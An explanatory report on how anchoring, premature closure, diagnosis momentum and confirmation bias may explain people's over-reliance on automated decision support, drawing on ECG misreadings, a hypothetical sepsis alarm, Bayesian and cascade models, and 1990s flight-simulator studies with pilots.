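# Anchoring, premature closure, diagnosis momentum and confirmation bias in over-reliance on automated decision support

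## What the biases are and how they differ

Automated decision support is any system that offers a person a diagnosis, classification, warning or plan and leaves the decision to that person. Examples are software that prints a reading across the top of a heart tracing and a cockpit display that warns of an engine fire. When these systems are wrong, the people reviewing their output often accept it anyway, sometimes with the contrary evidence in front of them. Over-reliance means accepting machine output that the reviewer had the means to recognise as wrong. Doctors who study misdiagnosis have named several ways a person gets stuck on a wrong answer, and four of them seem like possible explanations for over-reliance: anchoring, premature closure, diagnosis momentum and confirmation bias.

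*Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, published by a Japanese task force, describes a 71-year-old man who had an electrocardiogram at a medical check-up for local residents. He had atrial fibrillation, a condition in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, and which raises the risk of stroke. The tracing showed signs of it, above all a spacing between beats with no pattern. The software misread it as "first degree atrio-ventricular block with sinus arrhythmia", which means roughly that the heart's electrical signal travels a little slowly and that an otherwise normal rhythm speeds up and slows down. Neither usually needs treatment, and the man's follow-up was set for a year later.

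A tracing and a follow-up date can't show what the reviewer was thinking, but each bias could arise if a doctor read the printed line before looking at the tracing. Anchoring would mean that the printed words biased the doctor's own reading towards a normal rhythm before the doctor had measured any beats. Confirmation bias would mean that the doctor, looking for the small waves that mark a normal rhythm, mistook the ripples of fibrillation for them and attributed the uneven spacing to the "sinus arrhythmia" already on the page. Premature closure would mean setting the tracing aside at that point without asking what else makes a heartbeat irregular. Diagnosis momentum would mean that a second doctor found "first-degree block" in the notes a year later and treated it as settled. The task force has also met several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years after a reading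 of "normal sinus rhythm", though a long delay does not prove that anyone passed the label along.

Mistakes in the other direction are easier to count. The Swedish primary care study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covered 988 patients whose tracings the software had read as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter. The reading was wrong in 89 of them (9%). Physicians left 36 of the 89 errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients ended up on blood thinners they did not need. Some of this was probably over-reliance, but a physician who could not have recognised the error has a different problem. The researchers worked backwards from patient records, which are a poor guide to whether a given physician could read a difficult tracing unaided, or even looked at it.

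### Automation bias, omission, commission and complacency

The term automation bias came from research on cockpits. Computers had taken over more and more of the work of navigating aircraft and detecting and diagnosing faults, and some crews trusted the computer more than their own skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning, traces the idea from aviation into later studies of clinical decision support. By 2011, there was enough research for Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt to publish *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on healthcare. They worried that, although most studies found better overall performance with decision support, people often failed to recognise the new errors that came with it.

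Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contradictory information from other sources. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes an influential definition by Mosier and colleagues that emphasises effort. In this definition, people use the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as the Swedish physicians did when they prescribed blood thinners. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

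Commission and omission errors are easy to tell apart in a cockpit, where either a false alarm sounded or a true one stayed silent. The distinction is less clear with electrocardiogram software, which prints a reading every time. Whoever accepted the Japanese man's reading both adopted a wrong label and missed his atrial fibrillation. A sensible rule is to call it a commission error when the machine gave a specific wrong answer, and an omission error when it gave only "normal" or nothing. Definitions also vary in strictness. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, limits "commission error" to cases where clinicians follow wrong advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. Mosier and colleagues require only that the person follow the advice inappropriately, so their term also covers a clinician who never gathered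 contrary evidence.

Negative consultation is narrower still: a person changes a correct judgment to a wrong one after receiving machine advice. To detect it, researchers must record the person's judgment both before and after the advice. The first record shows that the person was able to reach the right answer without the machine. The measure misses reviewers who form no view of their own before reading the machine's advice.

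Complacency is the failure to monitor a trusted system, and it differs from automation bias in where the reviewer's attention went. A pilot who stops scanning the gauges because the autopilot has flown well for hours is complacent, whereas one who sees that the gauges disagree with the computer and follows the computer anyway shows automation bias. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when their shift is nearly over.

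A medication error described in Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) shows automation bias without complacency. A handwritten order called for 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. After an interruption, the staff member entering the order chose 300 mg of diltiazem, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. A nurse on the ward had meanwhile copied the handwritten order correctly into the patient's medication record. Another nurse, collecting the evening's drugs from an automated dispensing cabinet, noticed that the cabinet's display did not match the record and took the display to be right, so inattention does not explain this nurse's mistake. The patient received the diltiazem, and their blood pressure and heart rate dropped.

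Medical writers do not always keep the two terms apart. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for instance, defines complacency partly as over-relying on automation. Some human-factors researchers would merge the concepts, arguing that the underlying processes overlap. That may be right in theory, but it is unhelpful for anyone designing a remedy, because a reviewer who never looked at the evidence needs different help from one who looked and then discounted it.

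Even when defined more precisely, "automation bias" describes a pattern of behaviour without explaining its cause. The nurse may have thought the display was more up to date, or may have been in a hurry. The four diagnostic biases are worth testing as explanations because they describe more specifically what goes wrong in the reasoning.

### The four diagnostic biases

Anchoring gives the first value or answer seen too much influence on the final judgment. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for the group that started from 10 and 45 for the group that started from 65. Paying subjects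 for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The subjects moved away from the starting number, but not far enough, and psychologists still dispute why.

The starting point can also be a person's own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Students who saw the numbers in descending order gave a median answer of 2,250. Those who saw them in ascending order gave a median of 512, presumably because their first few multiplications gave a smaller result.

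In medicine the anchor is usually an impression rather than a number. *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002), which catalogues thirty biases and failed shortcuts in emergency medicine, describes a doctor who fixates too early on certain features of a case and then adjusts too little to new information. In the laboratory, a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error. But a machine reading that is right nine times in ten should influence a doctor's judgment, and only influence beyond what its accuracy justifies is anchoring.

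Weight of advice is a common measure of how much advice influences a person. It is the share of the distance from the person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers. A doctor who puts the chance of a tumour at 20%, sees the machine's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.75. This does not establish that the doctor anchored on the machine. The doctor's own 20% came first here, so anchoring in the strict sense would have kept the final answer near 20%. A better test changes the order while keeping the evidence and the advice the same. If reviewers who look at everything end up closer to the machine's answer when they see it first than when they see it last, they have anchored on it. If the advice has as much influence when it comes last, trust in the machine is the more likely explanation.

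Premature closure concerns the end of the search for a diagnosis. Graber and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, define it as "the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis was reached". They examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of them fatal, using records and, where possible, interviews with the clinicians. Premature closure was the most common cause, but it was seldom the only one. In the 93 cases that involved more than blameless error, they counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case, including faults in procedure, communication and thinking.

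That ranking needs some care because Graber and colleagues started from known errors, so they could not count the many occasions on which a doctor stops early and is right. People who review a case afterwards also know how it ended, and Croskerry's catalogue includes the problem that many errors look obvious only in hindsight. A log of what the reviewer opened, asked for or measured would be stronger evidence. If premature closure is the cause, the search should stop soon after an answer appears, and the unopened evidence should be enough to have changed the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who opens all the evidence and still keeps the wrong answer has some other problem.

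Confirmation bias can continue for as long as someone is looking for evidence. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence "in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". A reviewer who seeks evidence in a biased way keeps ordering tests, but mostly ones that could support the machine's answer. To test for biased interpretation, a researcher can show two groups the same ambiguous shadow on a scan, tell one group that the software found a tumour and the other that it found a scar, and ask how strongly the shadow supports each diagnosis. If each group rates the shadow as support for the answer it was given, the bias has affected how they interpret the evidence. Croskerry suggests that people favour confirming evidence because it feels good, whereas disconfirming evidence means starting again, which is more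 work.

Diagnosis momentum is the growing certainty of a label as it passes from one person to another without new evidence. In Croskerry's account, it often starts outside medicine with a relative's guess about the patient's symptoms. The guess then passes through the patient, a paramedic and a nurse to a physician, by which time it may seem almost certain. He distinguishes momentum, which may involve several intermediaries, from premature closure, in which one physician adopts a diagnosis without adequate verification. The initial label can also come from software. Once someone has copied the software's "first-degree block" into the notes, the next reader may not know that software produced it. A study can test for momentum by holding the evidence fixed and varying the label's history, to see whether readers grow surer of the same label because more people have handled it or because a "possible"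 has been dropped along the way.

### How the guides classify them

Teachers of clinical reasoning classify these terms differently. Monash University's *The Idiom’s Guide to Cognitive Bias in Diagnosis* treats anchoring and diagnostic momentum as subsets of confirmation bias and lists premature closure separately. The University of Pittsburgh's handout *Selected Biases* puts anchoring and momentum under premature closure and treats the confirmation biases as a separate family. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* lists anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure without a hierarchy.

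The inconsistencies also affect how individual cases are classified. Croskerry gives "jumping to conclusions" as a synonym for anchoring, while the Monash guide uses the phrase for premature closure. The Monash guide also says that confirmation bias reinforces momentum, which is odd if momentum is a kind of confirmation bias. Mandell (2024), in *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, illustrates anchoring with a man whose doctors suspect pancreatitis. His enzyme levels are normal and he has not had a drink in years, but the doctors decide that he is lying or that the laboratory made a mistake. By Nickerson's definition, that is confirmation bias. The distinction from automation bias is also unclear. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as accepting a system's guidance and ceasing to search for confirmatory evidence, which makes premature closure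 part of the definition.

Some of the confusion between these biases reflects real overlap. *Confirmation bias*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics, credits Nickerson with linking the bias to anchoring and to the outsized influence of early information. Croskerry gives anchoring and premature closure separate entries but writes that the first may lead to the second. Evidence could support or undermine such links, but a scheme that lists one bias under another assumes the link from the start.

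This report therefore keeps the four terms separate and uses each in the narrow sense that its own test can identify. Mandell's pancreatitis doctors count as a case of confirmation bias. He also describes consultants who accept an earlier working diagnosis without collecting their own data, and calls this a variation of premature closure. In the narrow sense, it is premature closure if the consultant stopped looking, and also diagnosis momentum if the label had changed from "probable" to "known" as it passed through the notes. More than one term can apply to the same case, but none applies to a wrong final answer if there is no record of how the reviewer reached it.

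## Theory: how the biases could combine in one reviewer

Suppose a hospital runs software that monitors patients' records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software raises an alarm for a woman who had an operation the day before. The doctor on duty takes the alarm as a starting point (anchoring). The doctor asks whether this could be sepsis and thinks of her fever and fast pulse more readily than of the operation, which could explain both (confirmation bias). These signs seem like enough evidence, so the doctor does not order the blood test that might have counted against sepsis (premature closure). A supervisor then starts antibiotics because of the alarm. The doctor on the next shift sees that the patient is already being treated for sepsis and assumes that a colleague had good reason to start treatment (diagnosis momentum).

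That last doctor could fall into all four biases at once, because the screen shows both the alarm and the treatment before the examination begins. The sequence is only a hypothesis, and it could fail at any step. For example, a doctor who anchors on the alarm but still orders the blood test has a good chance of finding the mistake. Psychologists and economists have developed theories of the separate steps, mostly without machines in mind. These theories make the sequence precise enough to test.

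### Why the first answer sticks

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as people starting from the anchor and adjusting too little. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons et al., 2010) describes the adjustment as a loop. A person asks whether the current estimate is good enough, moves it further from the anchor if not, and asks again. Most people find a wide range of values plausible, so they tend to stop near the edge closest to the anchor. A pathologist who thinks that anywhere from 20% to 50% of the cells on a slide could be cancerous would come down to about 50% from a machine's estimate of 70%, but would go up only to about 20% from an estimate of 5%.

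The psychologists Epley and Gilovich found evidence for this process, but mainly with anchors that people produce themselves. For example, a doctor who can't remember a newborn's normal heart rate might start from the adult rate, knowing it is too low, and adjust upwards. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who explained their reasoning described adjusting only when they had produced the anchor themselves. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust too little because they stop once they reach a plausible value.

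A machine's answer can act as an anchor that comes from outside the reviewer and is usually plausible. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argued that adjustment has trouble explaining the effect of such anchors, because a person who finds an anchor acceptable has no reason to move away from it. They cited an earlier experiment in which anchors between $65,900 and $83,900, all believable prices, influenced people's valuations of a house listed at $74,900.

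Their alternative is selective accessibility, in which considering an anchor makes knowledge that fits it easier to recall. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of about that length and looks for facts that would fit, such as the north-south distance across the United States. Those facts are still fresh in the person's mind when they estimate the real length.

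Strack and Mussweiler tested this on 32 students with questions about the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. For example, a student said whether the gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, then estimated its height. When both questions concerned the same dimension, students given the high anchor made estimates 1.75 standard deviations above those of students given the low one. The gap was only 0.24 standard deviations among students who compared the height with the anchor but then estimated the width. Changing the dimension should not have mattered if the number alone had caused the effect, whereas knowledge about the gate's height is little use for estimating its width. The experiment had only eight students in each condition, but the theory also has some support from a study of experts, in which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that an anchor had less influence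 on those who listed arguments against it.

Selective accessibility would connect anchoring to confirmation bias. A doctor who responds to the alarm by asking "could this be sepsis?" will recall what sepsis looks like, and will then notice the fever and the fast pulse. This can happen even if the doctor doesn't want the alarm to be right. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, which means looking for what one would expect to find if the hypothesis were true. Some psychologists consider it a rational all-purpose method, but it misleads when the findings fit another explanation equally well, as a fever does after an operation.

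The theories also differ over what should help. If people stop adjusting because adjustment takes effort, a warning or fewer distractions should move them further from the anchor, but the evidence for this is weak. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's work. One found evidence against the claim that a warning changes how far people adjust. The other had mixed results, finding anchoring again but concluding that neither warnings nor mental load altered it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor.

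Simmons and colleagues reply that people who distrust an anchor often don't know whether it is too high or too low. If some adjust their estimates up and others adjust down, the average hides the adjustment. They regard the two theories as complementary, as does *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes a third explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. This could matter to a reviewer whose own reading is far from the machine's.

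Selective accessibility still seems a better basis for the sequence than adjustment. Adjustment requires a scale, but much automated decision support produces a label. A label, like a number, can make evidence that agrees with it easier to recall.

### How more evidence can make a wrong belief stronger

The doctor also has to interpret new evidence as it arrives, so recall is only part of the problem. In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) model a person who interprets evidence badly. The person is choosing between two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. Evidence arrives one piece at a time, and each piece supports the true hypothesis with probability θ, which is greater than one half. The person always correctly reads evidence for the hypothesis they currently think more likely, but mistakes evidence against it for support with probability q. They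 don't know they do this, and otherwise update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose 75% of the evidence points to the right hypothesis (θ = 0.75) and a person misreads half of the evidence against their current view as support for it (q = 0.5). Once they lean towards the wrong hypothesis, a quarter of the evidence really does support it, and they misread half of the rest as support. So 62.5% of the evidence seems to confirm their view, and they tend to grow more certain. Rabin and Schrag calculate that, even with unlimited evidence, the person ends up permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis about 13% of the time, whereas an unbiased person would always reach the right one.

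This can happen only if q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one third when θ is 0.75. With a milder bias, less than half of the evidence appears to support the mistake, so more evidence eventually corrects it.

In the model, the person reads the first piece of evidence without bias because they have no belief yet for it to contradict. If that first piece is the machine's answer, and the machine is as accurate as any other piece of evidence, the 13% chance of ending up certain of the wrong answer is an average of about 2% when the machine is right and 48% when it is wrong. Recovery is even less likely when the evidence is weak. A person who starts out 60% confident in the wrong answer, sees evidence that is right only 55% of the time and misreads a third of the contrary pieces has almost an 80% chance of never giving up the mistake.

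Rabin and Schrag cite an experiment that makes it more plausible that people could count evidence against a belief as evidence for it. In the experiment, by Darley and Gross, students judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Students who thought she came from a poor neighbourhood put her at grade 3.90 on average, and those who thought she came from a well-off one put her at 4.29. Other students in each group first watched the same video, in which she answered questions with mixed success. Their averages were 3.71 and 4.67, so the same evidence had widened the gap between the groups. Ambiguity seems to matter, since a teacher has much less room to misread a multiple-choice test score. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, report a similar pattern in experiments on financial advice, where people used unclear signals to confirm their first impressions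 of an adviser.

The model would give much the same results if the person overlooked contrary evidence instead of misreading it, so one cannot tell from the final belief which happened.

Rabin and Schrag accept that it is often sensible to interpret an unclear finding in light of existing beliefs. If reliable software has labelled a heart rhythm as normal, a doctor can reasonably interpret a faint ripple on the tracing as a normal wave. But the doctor would be wrong to then treat the ripple as further evidence that the software is right. The ripple looked normal only because of the label, so the doctor would be counting the label twice.

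When examining evidence takes time, it can also be sensible to stop searching once one belief is strong enough. An alarm that raises the doctor's starting estimate brings that point closer, so anchoring could lead to premature closure without any further fault in the doctor's reasoning. The risk is that an early guess based on poor evidence interferes with interpreting better evidence later. In an experiment by Bruner and Potter, also cited by Rabin and Schrag, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Everyone saw the same final picture, but fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred version ever identified it, compared with over half of those who started with a slightly blurred one.

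### How copying can mislead a group

Diagnosis momentum needs more than one person. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how a group can go wrong even if nobody in it reasons badly. In its simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new treatment. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which is right with probability p, and can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

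The first person can only follow their own evidence. The second person can work out what that evidence was, and if their own points the other way, the two cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt the treatment. The third person then adopts it too, even if their own evidence is against it, because the two earlier decisions outweigh that evidence. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have adopted the treatment whatever their evidence. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them. This is called an informational cascade.

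If p is 0.75, the group settles on the right choice about 81% of the time. Each person alone would be right 75% of the time, so copying makes sense for each of them. But people who join the cascade pass on only their decisions, and their own evidence is lost. If they passed on their evidence too, a long enough line of people would almost always get the answer right.

Software that gives its answer first could start a cascade immediately. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the first person to decide is known to be the most accurate, the second follows regardless of their own evidence, and so does everyone else. This also means that, if everyone else is equally accurate, all those from the third person onwards are better off when the first is slightly less accurate than the others than when the first is slightly more accurate. A slightly less accurate first person leaves the second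 with a reason to use their own evidence, and the rest can learn from that decision. By the same logic, software that is slightly more accurate than the doctors and gives its answer before they look could leave them all relying on a single reading. For second opinions between doctors, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to withhold the first opinion from the second doctor.

They offer tonsillectomy as a possible example of a cascade. In England in 1938, surgeons removed tonsils at half the national rate in some regions and at three times the national rate in others, and the only explanation offered was local medical opinion. That pattern fits local cascades, although doctors who trained together might also agree for other reasons.

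A cascade differs slightly from diagnosis momentum. People in a cascade understand that the followers have added no information, so the hundredth adoption makes them no surer than the third did. Cascades are therefore fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one new piece of public evidence can be enough to break one, even if it is a little weaker than a single person's private evidence. In diagnosis momentum, certainty grows as the diagnosis is copied, so a late test result that contradicts it should have less effect.

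### A worked example

The sepsis alarm can show how large the combined error might be. Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have sepsis, and that the alarm goes off for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. The alarm is eight times as likely to go off for a patient with sepsis as for one without. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of sepsis by it. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so the alarm raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

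Next, the supervisor starts antibiotics. If the supervisor does this whenever the alarm goes off, without looking at the patient, the antibiotics are just as likely whether or not the patient has sepsis. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should stay at 47%. But the reviewer assumes that the supervisor examined the patient, counts the decision as independent evidence with a ratio of 4, and arrives at odds of 32 to 9, or 78%.

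Then a blood test comes back with a result that is a quarter as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without it, a likelihood ratio of 0.25. This should lower the probability of sepsis from 47% to 18%. A reviewer who has double-counted the alarm and also treats the result as weaker evidence than it is, with a ratio of 0.5, ends up at 64%.

| What the reviewer does | After the alarm | After the supervisor's action | After the blood test |
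|---|---|---|---|
| Makes neither mistake | 47% | 47% | 18% |
| Misreads the test | 47% | 47% | 31% |
| Double-counts the alarm | 47% | 78% | 47% |
| Makes both mistakes | 47% | 78% | 64% |
| Double-counts the alarm and never orders the test | 47% | 78% | 78% |

With these numbers, double-counting does more damage than misreading. The blood test only cancels the support that the reviewer wrongly took from the supervisor. Together, the two mistakes multiply the odds by eight, as a second, independent alarm would. The misreading is also mild by Rabin and Schrag's standards, since the reviewer still recognises that the test counts against sepsis.

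A belief of 64% does not prove that a reviewer made these particular mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) discusses base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common a condition is. Its example is a mammogram with the same accuracy as this alarm. When 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians sometimes answer 80%, the test's detection rate. A doctor who treated the sepsis alarm that way would reach 80% without knowing anything about the supervisor, almost the same as the double-counter's 78%. Researchers would need the doctor's estimates from before and after the supervisor acted to distinguish base rate neglect from double-counting.

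The doctor's actions reveal even less, because sepsis can kill quickly and a careful doctor might continue the antibiotics at either 18% or 64%. The difference would appear later, in whether the doctor kept looking for another cause of the fever.

### Rival explanations

The reviewer in that example takes in all the evidence but gives it the wrong weight. A doctor with six other patients may never look at the evidence, which would be complacency. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) for the view that blind trust often takes the place of checking. If the alarm system lets doctors turn their attention to other work, they should defer to it more when they have more competing tasks, and the ones who go wrong should be those who never opened the contrary test result. Among those who did open it, whether the alarm came before or after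 the result should make little difference.

Most research links automation bias to multitasking, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the machine's output is hard to verify. Inattention also does not explain the case of the nurse at the dispensing cabinet.

Other reviewers may have time to check but prefer not to. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, taken from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to supply the correct figure. Those who had to correct errors accepted more wrong suggestions. Anchoring does not predict this difference, because both groups saw the same kind of suggestions first. But if people were simply avoiding effort, paying them for accuracy should also have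 led to more checking. The bonus had no consistent effect, though it may have been too small to matter. People's attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance, with sceptics catching errors more reliably, so trust probably matters as well as effort.

Fear of blame could make a reviewer defer even when their reasoning is sound. A doctor may think a sepsis alarm is false and start antibiotics anyway, because ignoring a correct alarm would be harder to defend than obeying a false one. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a related model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers copy earlier managers to protect their reputations. If fear of blame is the cause, the doctor should still give a low probability of sepsis in an anonymous questionnaire, and should defer less if the hospital treats both kinds of mistake alike. The four biases should change the doctor's private estimate as well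 as the decision. A study that records only the final decision therefore can't distinguish fear of blame from a changed belief.

### When deference is not an error

The reviewer may also defer because the machine is more accurate. Suppose a tracing shows one of two rhythms, the software is right 90% of the time and the doctor 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 30% of tracings, and the software will be right in three quarters of those disagreements. A doctor who knows nothing else about the case should therefore follow the software whenever they disagree, which raises the doctor's accuracy from 75% to 90%.

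It also means abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one on 7.5% of all tracings. Each of these is a negative consultation, even though the doctor has followed the best available policy. So a count of negative consultations does not establish over-reliance unless it is reported with the number of cases in which the advice corrected a mistake. In this example, those cases are three times as common.

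von Felten and colleagues define appropriate reliance as following the machine when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong. This is a reasonable way to score an experiment, but a demanding standard for a person who has to decide before knowing the answer. The doctor who always defers would get full marks for accepting correct advice and none for resisting wrong advice.

The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. Rosbach and colleagues report that moving about 50% of the way toward advice (a weight of advice of 50%) is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent, but that people typically move only about 30%. The 50% figure suits an adviser about as accurate as the person being advised. If the reviewer's typical error is twice the machine's, and their errors are independent and not systematically too high or too low, the best weight on the machine's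 estimate is 80%. A reviewer who moves that far may look heavily anchored while weighing the advice correctly.

If deference is justified, reviewers should follow an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one, and follow any machine less on cases they can judge well themselves. Suppose the doctor reads one kind of tracing correctly 98% of the time, while the software is still right 90% of the time. When they disagree on such a tracing, the software has only about a 16% chance of being right, so the doctor should overrule it. A doctor who follows the software as readily on these tracings as on the difficult ones is over-relying on it.

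## Flight simulator experiments with pilots and automated advice

Knowing how well people would have done without a machine helps show whether they rely on it too much. In a flight simulator, researchers can give the same storm or failing gauge to people with and without automated advice, and can decide beforehand when the advice will be wrong. Experiments of this kind in the 1990s shaped the study of automation bias, though some provide much more evidence than others about what people were thinking.

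### A poor route through the storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Ten used a tool that let them sketch a route on a map, point by point, while the software calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the software for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both features and were also shown, at the start of each case, a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

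The software treated weather forecasts as certain, so on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. A western route was better, although the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes themselves chose the eastern route, as did three of those who could ask the software for a route and four of those who saw its suggestion at the start.

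Layton and colleagues conclude that a system's design can induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. This claim is too strong, because one pilot chose the same route without any suggestion, compared with four who received one, and that difference could easily be due to chance. If the design had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

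Nine of the ten pilots who saw the eastern route first also worked out a very different route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask. Most of the ten had therefore kept looking, which counts against premature closure. Several pilots plotted the western route, rejected it after noticing the turbulence, and went back to the software's suggestion. They were thinking aloud, and gave no sign of wondering whether the forecast around the eastern route might be wrong.

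The pilots judged the western route by forecast turbulence, which the software had designed the eastern route to avoid. By that standard the eastern route probably did look better, so the fact that the pilots seem to have been harder on the western route isn't clear evidence of confirmation bias. Layton and colleagues blame the habit of rejecting an option on a single criterion. The sketcher who chose the eastern route had a similar problem. He picked each leg by looking only at the next few points on the map, and said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable.

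The experiment provides even less evidence about anchoring. Pilots who had to ask for a route could loosen the limits and get the western route instead, so the groups differed in what they saw as well as when they saw it. The two groups' results also differed by only one pilot.

Another case, a flight east from Portland, gives clearer evidence that the tool changed how pilots searched for routes. All 30 pilots went north around a line of thunderstorms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the software, 18 accepted one that passed close to the storm. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, only two chose that path and six stayed further away. Four of these ten also worked out a southern route in detail, which none of the other 20 did. Both differences were statistically significant.

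Layton and colleagues attribute the caution to sketching the route. To choose the next leg, a pilot had to zoom in on the point where the route could turn towards the destination. There the pilot could see how close that leg came to the storm, and might wonder what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the other pilots looked at a map of the whole country and thought the software's route seemed fine.

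This looks more like premature closure, but the suggested route was reasonable, so accepting it was not over-reliance. Nine out of ten pilots accepted the route whether the software offered it unprompted or they asked for it. Sketching also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which added about eight minutes, while 19 of the 20 pilots with more help went north. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map.

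### The engine fire that pilots remembered

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots with a false alarm, a simpler problem than route planning, where pilots can reasonably disagree about how much risk to take. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine based on the false message.

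On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdowns are therefore hard to defend as sensible trust in a reliable alarm, because they went against the pilots' own judgment of what to do.

In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) looks back on experiments that she and her colleagues published in 1998 and 2001. Pilots justified shutting down an engine by citing several indicators that they remembered confirming an engine fire, but those indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots may see what they expect to see.

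Phantom memory is the best evidence for confirmation bias in these experiments. One would expect it if pilots misread contrary evidence as support, as the person in Rabin and Schrag's model does. Selective accessibility could also explain it. The alarm would bring to mind what an engine fire looks like, and a pilot could then mistake the thought of a high temperature for a reading.

But the pilots gave their accounts after they had shut down the engine and had a decision to defend. They had also heard about the other indicators before the flight. A pilot could have obeyed the alarm without checking anything and only later come to remember supporting evidence. In that case, the commission error would have led to the false memory. Researchers could test this by freezing the simulator just before the pilot acts and asking what the instruments show. Tracking the pilot's eyes would also help,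 although people can look at a gauge without taking in the reading.

We can infer very little about the cause from the shutdown alone. A pilot might have anchored on the message, stopped checking too soon, been too busy to look, or decided that a possible fire was too dangerous to ignore. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the automation caused the difference, but any of these explanations could still account for why it had that effect.

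A later experiment by Mosier and colleagues (2007) examined how pilots search for information. When indicators conflicted, pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis and checked and double-checked more information, which is the opposite of what premature closure predicts. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. This resembles premature closure, but ending a search for lack of time is different from ending it because one feels sure too soon.

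### What an imperfect aid adds and takes away

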